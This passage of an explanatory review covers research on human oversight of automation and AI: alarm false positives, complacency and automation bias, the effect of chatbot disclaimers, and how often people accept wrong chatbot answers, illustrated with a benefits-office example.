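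The table also assumes that staff heed real and false alerts equally often. Doctors who can tell at a glance which alerts are real would do better with the sensitive alarm, because it gives them 90 real alerts instead of 70. But they would spend more time checking, because they would have 1,080 alerts to look at instead of 169.

Most alerts here are false mainly because dangerous prescriptions are rare. If 1,000 of the 10,000 prescriptions were dangerous, the same sensitive alarm would catch 900 of them and raise 900 false alarms, so half its alerts would be real. A vendor can therefore report impressive accuracy from a test sample full of dangerous cases, even though most of the alarm's alerts on a ward will be false. The same arithmetic applies to AI auditors that flood human reviewers with possible errors.

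### Responding to an alarm and trusting its silence

An alarm also conveys something when it stays quiet. The engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is taking no precautions while it is silent. (Meyer's "reliance" is narrower than the word's meaning elsewhere in these pages, so "relying on silence" stands for it here.)

In principle, a user should decide whether to act on an alert based on how often alerts are real, and whether to relax during a silence based on how often silences are safe. The sensitive alarm in the table has unreliable alerts but very reliable silences, since only one in 892 of the prescriptions it passes is dangerous, compared with one in 328 for the strict alarm. An ideal user would double-check its alerts and leave the prescriptions it doesn't flag unchecked.

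In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested whether people behave this way. They had 32 students steer a target on a screen with a joystick while watching a gauge. The students had to work out mentally whether the gauge had left its safe range and press a key if it had. Some had no help, and others heard a voice alert from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The experimenters told them in advance which kind of error to expect. Half of the 80 trials contained a real failure.

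| Aid | Failures announced, of 40 | False alarms, of 40 | Students' sensitivity | Response time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 |

Students whose aid raised false alarms detected failures less well and more slowly than students with no aid. They also steered worse, even while the aid was silent. This aid never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the aid gave an alert, but they evidently kept checking. Misses did less damage, as students whose aid was prone to them watched the gauge more, as they should have, and responded to the aid's rare alerts as quickly as students with the perfect aid.

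Each group in the earlier study had only about eight students, and both faulty aids made an unrealistic number of errors, all of one kind. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012), in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, gave 60 students an aid that made both kinds of error. The students searched blurred images for the digit 3, and saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat" before each image. They relied on the green cues when 95% of the red cues were right, but showed no reliance on them when only 75% of the red cues were right, although 90% of the green cues were right in both groups. Making the green cues less accurate had no detectable effect on how students responded to the red ones.

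False alarms therefore seem to make people respond less when an alarm sounds and also stop trusting it when it is silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may be more noticeable than misses, which can pass without anyone realising. That can't fully explain the second result, since Wiczorek and colleagues told students after every image whether they had been right.

The same experiment contains evidence of under-reliance. The cues improved performance only in the groups where at least 90% of the cues of each colour were right, and even the students in those groups would have done better by simply following the cues.

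### Why people miss rare things

Besides overlooking things with low contrast, people miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the founding experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Later researchers found the effect when people searched baggage scans and mammograms, and when they watched for road hazards.

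*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers required more evidence before reporting one. This criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity didn't change reliably. Professionals showed about the same shift as novices. The true effect may be smaller, because fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data and smaller studies reported larger shifts, which suggests publication bias.

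Part of this shift is sensible, since the right criterion depends on how common targets are. The shift becomes a mistake when missing a target is much worse than a false alarm, as it usually is with tumours and weapons.

Feedback after every image made the shift larger. When targets are rare, it nearly always shows that there was nothing to find, which teaches people to expect nothing. Many real jobs lack such immediate feedback, so laboratory experiments may overstate the problem. But simply knowing that targets are rare can have the same effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew how common cancerous cells were and received no feedback during the main task. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students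 missed 51% of the cancerous ones.

Adding more readers didn't help. If each of three people has a chance $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

which is lower than $p$ whenever $p$ is below one half. Since the students missed slightly more than half of the rare cells, majority votes missed even more, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones.

Making targets seem more common works better. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. Each student did the task with and without 50 extra displays. For about half of the students, the extra displays were scattered among the ordinary ones and all contained a T. For the others, they came in a single block halfway through, and only half contained a T. After each extra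 display, the students learned whether it had contained a T and, if so, where. Both methods helped them find more of the rare targets in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The students also searched for longer before deciding that there was no T. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often the extra displays contained the matching kind. Airports already insert fictitious weapons into baggage scans, mainly to train and monitor staff, but this result suggests that inserting guns might do little to help staff detect explosives.

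Several other remedies failed, including making people wait before they answered and showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. One reason may be that people's attention often drifts from the task as a whole. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) reached the conclusion in their title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, after an experiment with 60 people.

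### Standing notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

A notice under every chatbot answer is a constant alert. It appears with both right and wrong answers, so it can't help people tell them apart. At most, it can make people more careful in general.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the notice on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the notice and 15.3% without it. This is a clear null result, but both groups gave the advice little weight, so the notice had little room to reduce its influence. The trial also couldn't measure over-reliance, because both diagnoses were plausible.

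Making people acknowledge a warning didn't help in another experiment. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people wrote about their political opinions and then received an AI-written version. Some had to click through a pop-up warning, for instance, that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme. The pop-ups had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

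One experiment did find a benefit from reminding people to verify AI advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people two logic questions from a law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered, saw advice from a language model, which for some ended with the reminder, and answered again. When the advice on the logic questions differed from their first answer, people who saw the reminder rejected wrong advice 56% of the time, compared with 44% without it, and accepted right advice 71% of the time, compared with 66%. The improvement in the ratio between accepting good and bad advice was statistically significant for the logic questions but not for the jars, and final accuracy didn't differ significantly on either task.

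Bo and colleagues warn that the benefit may fade as people get used to the reminder. Their participants answered only four questions, too few to test this. The medical students, by contrast, may have seen ChatGPT's own notice many times before the trial began. A later section separately covers warnings given before a task.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this research and concludes that general warnings are among the easiest measures to deploy but have the weakest and most mixed effects of those studied. The law still relies partly on disclosure. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires organisations to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and to make AI-generated content identifiable. A notice also may not protect the organisation much. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible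 for its chatbot's misleading answer even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. O'Donnell reports in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* that some companies are dropping medical disclaimers.

### When flags help

Flags can improve detection even when many of them are wrong. In the experiments in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, people searched for a T among Ls while boxes marked likely targets. The boxes substantially improved detection of the targets even when only half of them were right. Yet people did worse with Dixon and colleagues' aid, even though 56% of its alerts were real, probably because those alerts took more effort to check. People could check a box by glancing at the marked letter, but students had to stop steering and do mental arithmetic to check a voice alert.

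Timing and usefulness matter too. Hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. The reminders Ancker and colleagues studied usually appeared at that moment. One doctor wanted an alert when all of a patient's blood results were back, since doctors spent much of the day thinking about that.

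Removing poor alerts also seems to help, though not always by much. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* describes primary care practices whose alert system filtered out many unimportant warnings. Doctors there accepted 40% of the remaining warnings, a high rate for drug alerts. When a children's hospital retired irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%.

Flags on AI output are promising when they point to a particular weakness. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments on three kinds of task in which people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. Marking individual words has been less successful. Bo and colleagues highlighted words that the model had assigned a low probability, and on the logic questions people rejected more of the wrong advice (62% compared with 44%). They also seemed to accept less of the right advice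 (52% compared with 66%), although that drop could be chance. A word can be improbable without being wrong, so the highlighting may have made people more cautious without showing them where the errors were.

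## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore an alarm, but people whose machine is nearly always right may stop looking at anything else. Aviation investigators were among the first to describe this second problem. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet while they worked on a landing-gear light that wouldn't come on. The altitude hold disengaged, probably because someone bumped the control column, and nobody noticed the descent until just before the plane crashed in the Everglades. About a hundred people died. The investigators concluded that the crew had failed to monitor their instruments during the last four minutes of flight.

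A few years later, NASA began collecting confidential incident reports from pilots, and the staff who classified them called such lapses "complacency". They defined it as self-satisfaction that may reduce vigilance, based on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Investigators kept finding examples. After an Airbus A330 crashed during an autopilot test in June 1994, they judged the crew overconfident, and critics alleged that the crew would have saved the aircraft if they had taken control four seconds earlier.

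Such reports can't establish that automation makes people check less. Investigators judge the crew knowing how the flight ended, and they don't examine the many flights on which crews checked their instruments just as rarely and landed safely.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that the trouble comes from the work automation leaves to people. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they leave those operators every task they couldn't work out how to automate, including watching the automation. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, explain that an irony in Bainbridge's sense is a solution that makes the problem bigger.

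Bainbridge cites vigilance research that found even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, go further and call perfect vigilance fundamentally impossible. An alarm can monitor instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. A traditional remedy was to make operators write readings in a log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A benefits office that makes officers tick a box marked "file reviewed" may have the same problem.

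Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to check that it works properly. The computer takes more factors into account and works faster, so the person can't retrace its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The benefits officer can do better by reading the file. But an officer who asks only whether the summary sounds reasonable will accept its plausible statement that the man can walk 200 metres.

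Someone who has only been watching also lacks the knowledge needed to take over. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who steps in when an alarm sounds has no time for that. (A later section covers skills that fade through lack of use.)

Checking everything can also make performance worse. In a 1980 study that Bainbridge cites, operators performed worse with a computer aid than without one, because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

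### Monitoring with other work to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people used a PC flight simulation in four 30-minute sessions. They steered to keep a target centred and managed the fuel in a set of tanks, while the computer monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. When it missed one, participants were supposed to notice and respond.

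For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, and it caught either 14 or 9 of every 16 malfunctions. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught 33% of the malfunctions the computer missed, compared with 82% for people with changing reliability, according to Parasuraman and Manzey's later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*.

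Average reliability was about the same in both conditions, so it can't explain the gap. People whose computer changed in reliability had seen it get worse as well as better, which gave them a reason to keep checking. The constant condition also included people whose computer missed nearly half of the malfunctions. People may therefore relax because a machine is predictable, even when it isn't especially reliable.

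When Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, so that participants only had to monitor, participants were very good at noticing problems the computer missed, however reliable it was. They could evidently read the gauges, but failed to do so when the two other tasks also needed their attention.

This is the most direct experimental link between load and complacency. But the load came from doing several tasks at once, not from having too many pages to read, and both experiments were small. The computer's misses were also frequent, at least two every ten minutes, while the benefits system might make one mistake in fifty claims. People find rare things harder to spot.

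In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton offer a rival explanation. They propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little, so it isn't available when something goes wrong. That doesn't fit the 1993 results, in which the least busy people did best. But watching for frequent malfunctions for thirty minutes still gives people a fair amount to do, so the theory may apply better to a driver on an empty motorway or an operator on a quiet night shift.

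### Following the aid against the gauges

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested for both omission and commission errors. Eighty students flew a basic simulator, half with only the gauges and half with an added computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The experimenters told everyone that the gauges were 100% reliable. They told the students with the computer that it was very reliable but could be wrong, so those students had good reason to believe the gauges if the two disagreed.

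Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students using a computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed only 3% of the same events. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

The students without the aid missed so few events that the aid could hardly reduce misses. Suppose they would also have missed 3% of all other events, and that students with the aid caught every event it announced. Because students with the aid missed 41% of unannounced events, the aid would reduce total misses only if it left fewer than about 7% of events unannounced (41% of 7% is about 3%). In a harder task, where unaided people missed 20% of events, the aid could leave almost half of all events unannounced and still help,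 if people using it still missed 41% of those.

The 65% figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid had no wrong recommendations to follow. Some students may have misread the gauges. But students followed most of the wrong prompts even though the experimenters had described the gauges as perfect. A later section covers how often people accept wrong answers from chatbots, which they can rarely check against anything as reliable.

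Aviation Today, which also interviewed Skitka, lists several possible reasons for the errors. People avoid mental effort when they can. They work less hard in groups (each person claps less loudly in a group than alone, for instance) and may treat the computer as a colleague who shares the responsibility. They may also defer to it as an authority. The experiment's results can't show which of these reasons explain the errors.

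Professional pilots made a similar mistake. In simulated flights, the cockpit's alert system gave a false engine fire message. Nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of fire were available. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running, so they knew the correct rule but hadn't applied it. Some also remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator hadn't displayed.

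### What happens to attention

Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both complacency and automation bias to attention. In the benefits office, the process would start with an officer who has too much to do and a system whose recommendations have been sound for months. The officer spends less time on the files and more on phone calls and the claims that the system hasn't processed. Nothing visibly goes wrong, which seems to confirm that the files didn't need the time, so the officer looks at them even less. When the system makes a mistake, the officer either doesn't see the evidence of the mistake or sees it without taking it in.

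The withdrawal of attention is the better-documented part. In an experiment, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found that air traffic controllers who missed a conflict between aircraft after the automation failed had looked at the radar less. Driving research also suggests that what people do with their freed attention matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of experiments, reports that drivers can be more aware of their surroundings with automation than without it if they have a reason to look for things, but that their awareness gets worse if they take up other tasks. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe the findings on partly automated cars as mixed, with drivers looking away from the road much more in some studies but not in others.

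People can look at the evidence and still not use it. In 1997 Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the automated gauges from the edge of the screen to the centre, and people with constant automation still monitored them poorly. Manzey's group used a simulated spacecraft life-support system in which a computer diagnosed faults and people could call up the readings to check its diagnosis. Some of the people who accepted a wrong diagnosis hadn't called up all the readings they needed, but others had. A log of which pages the benefits officer opened would therefore show only some of these failures.

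*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a different mechanism. In this computer simulation of an operator, complacency is a learned habit of not responding, which develops because the automation keeps dealing with events before the operator has to. The model also accounts for an experimental finding that people stay better at monitoring when they are given back control of the task at intervals. Both the habit and the shift of attention could contribute to complacency, and they lead to similar predictions.

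Parasuraman and Manzey's review concludes that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't overcome it. This follows from their account, because practice with a machine that works gives people more evidence that they needn't check it. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to clinical software and call the result "learned carelessness". The review also concludes that automation bias can affect teams and that training and instructions can't prevent it. The claim about training is too strong as a general rule, because in a 2008 experiment by Manzey's group, practice that included automation failures led people to check more thoroughly, though it didn't eliminate their errors.

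### Does more automation make failures worse?

A benefits system could sort the file, summarise it, recommend a decision or send the refusal letter itself. Researchers call these steps degrees of automation (DOA). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which more automation helps people perform better with less work while it functions, but makes them do worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

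Their main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of them published in 2014. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by people's performance, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. The average agreement was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 after it broke down and people had to do the task by hand. The second average comes from only nine experiments, five of which found that more automation made the breakdown harder to handle.

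The trade-off looked much steeper, at 0.68 and −0.90, in six experiments comparing automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. This suggests that a summary without a recommendation would be safer for the benefits officer. But not all six experiments included a breakdown, so the −0.90 is based on very little data. The rankings also left out effect sizes and treated any statistically non-significant difference as a tie.

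Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect on licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness of the situation improved as automation increased, the opposite of what the effect predicts. Their workload and handling of failures didn't change as predicted either.

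Wickens and colleagues replied that this wasn't a proper test. The crews' computerised procedures kept working while a valve in the plant failed to close. The experiment therefore tested whether automation helps people deal with a plant fault, and there is no reason to expect more automation to make them worse at that. Jamieson and Skraaning also measured awareness by asking crews which readings were important, and experienced crews might know that without knowing the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real difference. The crews' own ratings did suggest that they felt more out of touch as automation increased.

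In an exchange with another critic, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that complex systems are fundamentally different from simple ones, and doubt that anyone can work out from experimental data how people will perform in them. They are right that the evidence from realistic workplaces is thin. But the benefits office needs to know what happens when the AI itself is wrong, and the nuclear experiment didn't test that. The lumberjack effect remains plausible for the office but isn't well established there.

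The type of help that fails may matter too. In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), people doing a simulated air traffic control task had both more advanced automation and simple highlighting of aircraft that might conflict. When the highlighting also failed, they were worse at noticing that the advanced automation had failed, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to know where to look. An AI system that both highlights passages and recommends a decision could easily fail in this way. If it overlooks page 131, it will leave the page out of its recommendation and won't highlight it either.

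### When checking less is the right decision

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to inferring complacency from missed failures. To call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", they wrote in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. Someone with several things to watch will sometimes be looking elsewhere when one of them goes wrong, even if they divide their attention perfectly. Moray and Inagaki proposed comparing people with an ideal monitor, which supplies the benchmark that the definition of complacency requires.

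A simple sum gives such a benchmark for the benefits office. Suppose that a quick check of a recommendation against the file takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and that a missed error costs 100 minutes of people's time later on. If $p$ is the system's error rate, the average time that a check saves is

$$p \times 0.8 \times 100 = 80p \text{ minutes}$$

At an error rate of 2%, a check saves 1.6 minutes. That is less than the 2 minutes it takes, so the officer should skip it. At 5%, it saves 4 minutes and is worth doing. The two sides balance at 2.5%, which comes from a general formula:

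$$\text{break-even error rate} = \frac{\text{cost of a check}}{\text{share of errors it catches} \times \text{cost of a missed error}}$$

An officer who never checks is therefore complacent if the system errs on 5% of claims but not if it errs on 2%, even though the officer behaves the same way in both cases. The formula also applies to Bainbridge's impossible task. If the system is so hard to follow that a check catches only 20% of errors, the break-even rate rises to 10%, and checking a system that errs less often than that wastes time.

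Whether checking is worthwhile depends on whose time is counted. Most of the time lost to a wrong refusal is the claimant's. If the officer loses only 20 of the 100 minutes to the appeal, checking isn't worth the officer's own time until the error rate reaches 12.5%. At an error rate of 5%, every officer could be using their own time sensibly while the office as a whole checked far too little.

Workload also changes how much checking is worthwhile. If the time spent on a check would otherwise go to work worth twice as much, the check uses the equivalent of 4 minutes and the break-even rate doubles to 5%. Busy people should therefore check less, so the fact that people in the 1993 experiment missed more when they had three tasks doesn't by itself prove they were complacent.

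*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of benchmark to earlier data from a flight simulation. According to the model, the best pattern of looking did not depend on how reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation fell further short of that pattern than others, so they monitored badly. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Skitka's students are harder to defend, because those without the aid had the same gauges and missed only 3% of the events. Students with the aid may have cared more about saving effort than about accuracy, since no real aircraft was at risk.

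The calculation so far treats all claims alike, which can make checking look less useful than it is. Suppose 20 of every 100 claims involve recent surgery, and the system errs on 6% of those and 1% of the rest. The overall error rate is 2%. Checking all 100 claims would take 200 minutes and save 160. Checking only the 20 surgery claims would take 40 minutes and save 96. An officer who knows where the system tends to fail can therefore save time by checking those claims, even when checking every claim would take more time than it saves.

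### Why never checking prevents learning

All of this assumes that the officer knows the error rate. An officer who never opens a file sees a series of recommendations with nothing visibly wrong, whether the rate is 2% or 5%. Such a series is equally likely under both rates, so by the rule for updating odds it shouldn't change the officer's opinion. But the officer will probably become more confident, because months have passed without any sign of trouble.

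Some errors come to light later, but they are not representative of all errors. Claimants who were wrongly refused may appeal months later, often to a different office, or they may give up. People who wrongly received a payment have little reason to complain.

Checking does provide evidence about the error rate, but slowly. A check catches 80% of errors, so it will find one in 1.6% of claims if the error rate is 2%, and in 4% if the rate is 5%. The chance of finding nothing in 50 checks is 45% at the lower rate and 13% at the higher one. Fifty clean checks therefore multiply the odds of the lower rate over the higher one by about 3.4, and a hundred multiply them by about 12.

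Gathering this evidence takes little time compared with what it can save. If the error rate is 2%, checking a random 100 claims takes 200 minutes and saves 160, so the office loses 40 minutes. If the rate is 5% and the office finds this out, it can save a net 2 minutes on every claim it checks from then on, or 4,000 minutes over the next 2,000 claims. One sample of 100 could mislead, since it would turn up an average of 1.6 errors at the lower rate and 4 at the higher one, a difference that chance could easily hide. The rate can also change when a supplier updates the software or a new kind of claim arrives. The office would therefore have to keep checking a few claims at random, even in periods when checking every claim would take more time than it saves.

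## How often do people accept wrong answers from AI chatbots?

The students in Skitka's study followed most of a computer's wrong prompts even though they had reliable gauges that they could check. People who ask a chatbot a question usually have nothing as reliable to check the answer against, and the chatbot also gives reasons for it. How often they accept a wrong answer varies widely. In one set of experiments from 2026, the rate was 21% in one condition and 96% in another, depending largely on how sure people were beforehand and whether they had found out about the AI's earlier mistakes.

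### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested 1,372 people on seven puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In a typical puzzle of this kind, a notebook and a pen cost £1.10 together, and the notebook costs £1 more than the pen. Many people think the pen costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Some participants worked alone, while others could choose whether to use a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, shown next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

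In the first of three experiments, people with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Across all puzzles, including those where they didn't consult it, they scored 71% when the chatbot had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. People working alone scored 46%, so access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by just over 14 when it was wrong.

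The 80% figure overstates the harm the faulty AI did, because people working alone got more than half of these puzzles wrong anyway. If the chatbot had no effect when people didn't open it, the whole 14.3-point drop in accuracy came from the 53% of puzzles on which they did. Accuracy on those puzzles then fell by roughly 27 points (14.3 divided by 0.528). Out of every 100 wrong answers they received, people accepted 80, but only about 27 of these replaced a right answer. Shaw and Nave didn't ask people for an answer before they saw the AI's, so their data can't show which 27.

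People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77% compared with 65% for people without it, although about half of its answers were wrong. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident than the others.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. But they infer the lack of scrutiny from people's answers, so someone who read the AI's explanation, thought about it and found it convincing would also count as having surrendered.

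If overload makes people rely on AI too much, a shortage of time should lead them to accept more wrong answers. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 228 people 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 others as long as they liked. The hurried group followed 72% of the AI's wrong answers and the unhurried group 75%, so there was no sign of the effect. Hurried people scored lower, at 39% compared with 52%, but time pressure reduced accuracy by a similar amount whether the AI was right or wrong. When hurried people rejected a wrong answer, they replaced it with another wrong one more often than unhurried people did. This is a limited test of overload, though, because everyone could still read the whole question, whereas an officer with forty minutes for 180 pages can't read all the evidence.

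In the third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and found out immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback, and accepted slightly more of its right ones. This could reflect greater skill at the puzzles rather than better judgment of the AI, because payment and feedback also made people better at the puzzles themselves. On the one puzzle that everyone did without the AI, the group with payment and feedback scored 64% and the other group 42%. With a faulty AI, they scored 45.5% and 31%, drops of about 19 and 12 points. The difference between these drops could be chance, but there is no sign that payment and feedback made the drop smaller.

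### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured how often people declined to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not. Declining is often the best response to a hard question. The five experiments, with 3,132 people, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. People could write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. Written descriptions of films seldom include such details, so the AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always made up an answer.

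In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 3%. Nothing was at stake, so people may have entered the AI's guesses without believing them. The next experiment also measured confidence, and its results suggest that people did believe the AI. Without AI or payment, people answered 28% of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. With AI, they answered 10% correctly and rated their confidence at 76.

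People answered more questions with the AI but got fewer right. Out of every 100 questions, people without it got 28 right and 55 wrong, and declined to answer 17. People with it got 10 right and 89 wrong, and declined one. Of the 34 extra wrong answers, about 16 replaced an "I don't know" and 18 replaced a right answer.

In two later experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues offered some people 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining to answer. Every question included a reminder of these terms. In one experiment people had to ask for the AI's advice, and in the other it appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search results. The table shows the outcomes per 100 questions. The figures without AI come from the experiment where people had to ask for advice, but they were similar in the other experiment.

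| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, no AI | 28 | 40 | 32 |
| No payment, advice on request | 11 | 87 | 2 |
| No payment, automatic advice | 7 | 92 | 1 |
| Payment, no AI | 27 | 32 | 41 |
| Payment, advice on request | 16 | 76 | 8 |
| Payment, automatic advice | 14 | 79 | 7 |

Unrequested advice had much the same effect as advice on request. Payment led people to consult the AI less when they had the choice and to give more right answers when they had AI, but it closed only part of the gap with people who had no AI. At these rates, a paid person would lose about 3 cents over the six questions without AI and about 36 cents with advice on request.

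Under these terms, answering pays only if a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In the earlier experiment, people with both payment and AI rated their confidence at about 74 out of 100. If they meant that as a 74% chance of being right, they were overconfident, but choosing to answer was reasonable given that belief.

### Finding out that the AI was wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues never told participants during the task that the AI's answers were wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people stop following an AI that keeps making mistakes. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the AI which answer to argue for and allowed it to make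 things up. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" AI always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the AI disagreed with every participant, and the researchers recorded how many switched to its answer.

In the third of four experiments, the fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, at 95% on average, so the AI always argued for a wrong answer on that question. The table shows how often it persuaded people.

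| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People clearly distinguished the two AIs only when they got feedback. Without it, the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The 67% is the share of people who gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of when a previously reliable AI gave a wrong one. Feedback protected people from an AI that was always wrong, but it may have made them more likely to accept the first mistake of one that had always been right. Each group had only about 50 people, so the percentages are rough.

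People were much easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one they had answered with little confidence, and the AI was right about half the time. Without feedback, the AI persuaded about 90% of people, regardless of its record. With feedback, the helpful AI persuaded 95% and the unhelpful one 61%. When the helpful AI argued for a wrong answer, 96% accepted it.

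Knowing something about the subject helped people spot false arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled their data and estimated that people who were 90% confident were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true answer than a false one. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about one point. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they will often be only about 50% confident.

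Even people who resisted false answers didn't become warier of the AI. In the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with participants who got no feedback, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones in the early conversations. Yet those who had been arguing with the unhelpful AI were no more likely to reject its next answer. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. The benefits officer is in a similar position, since officers never hear about many of their wrong refusals.

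These conversations were unusual because the AI had instructions to defend its mistakes, and it conceded in only 4% of them. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions and may give way when the user objects.

### Is it a mistake to follow a chatbot?

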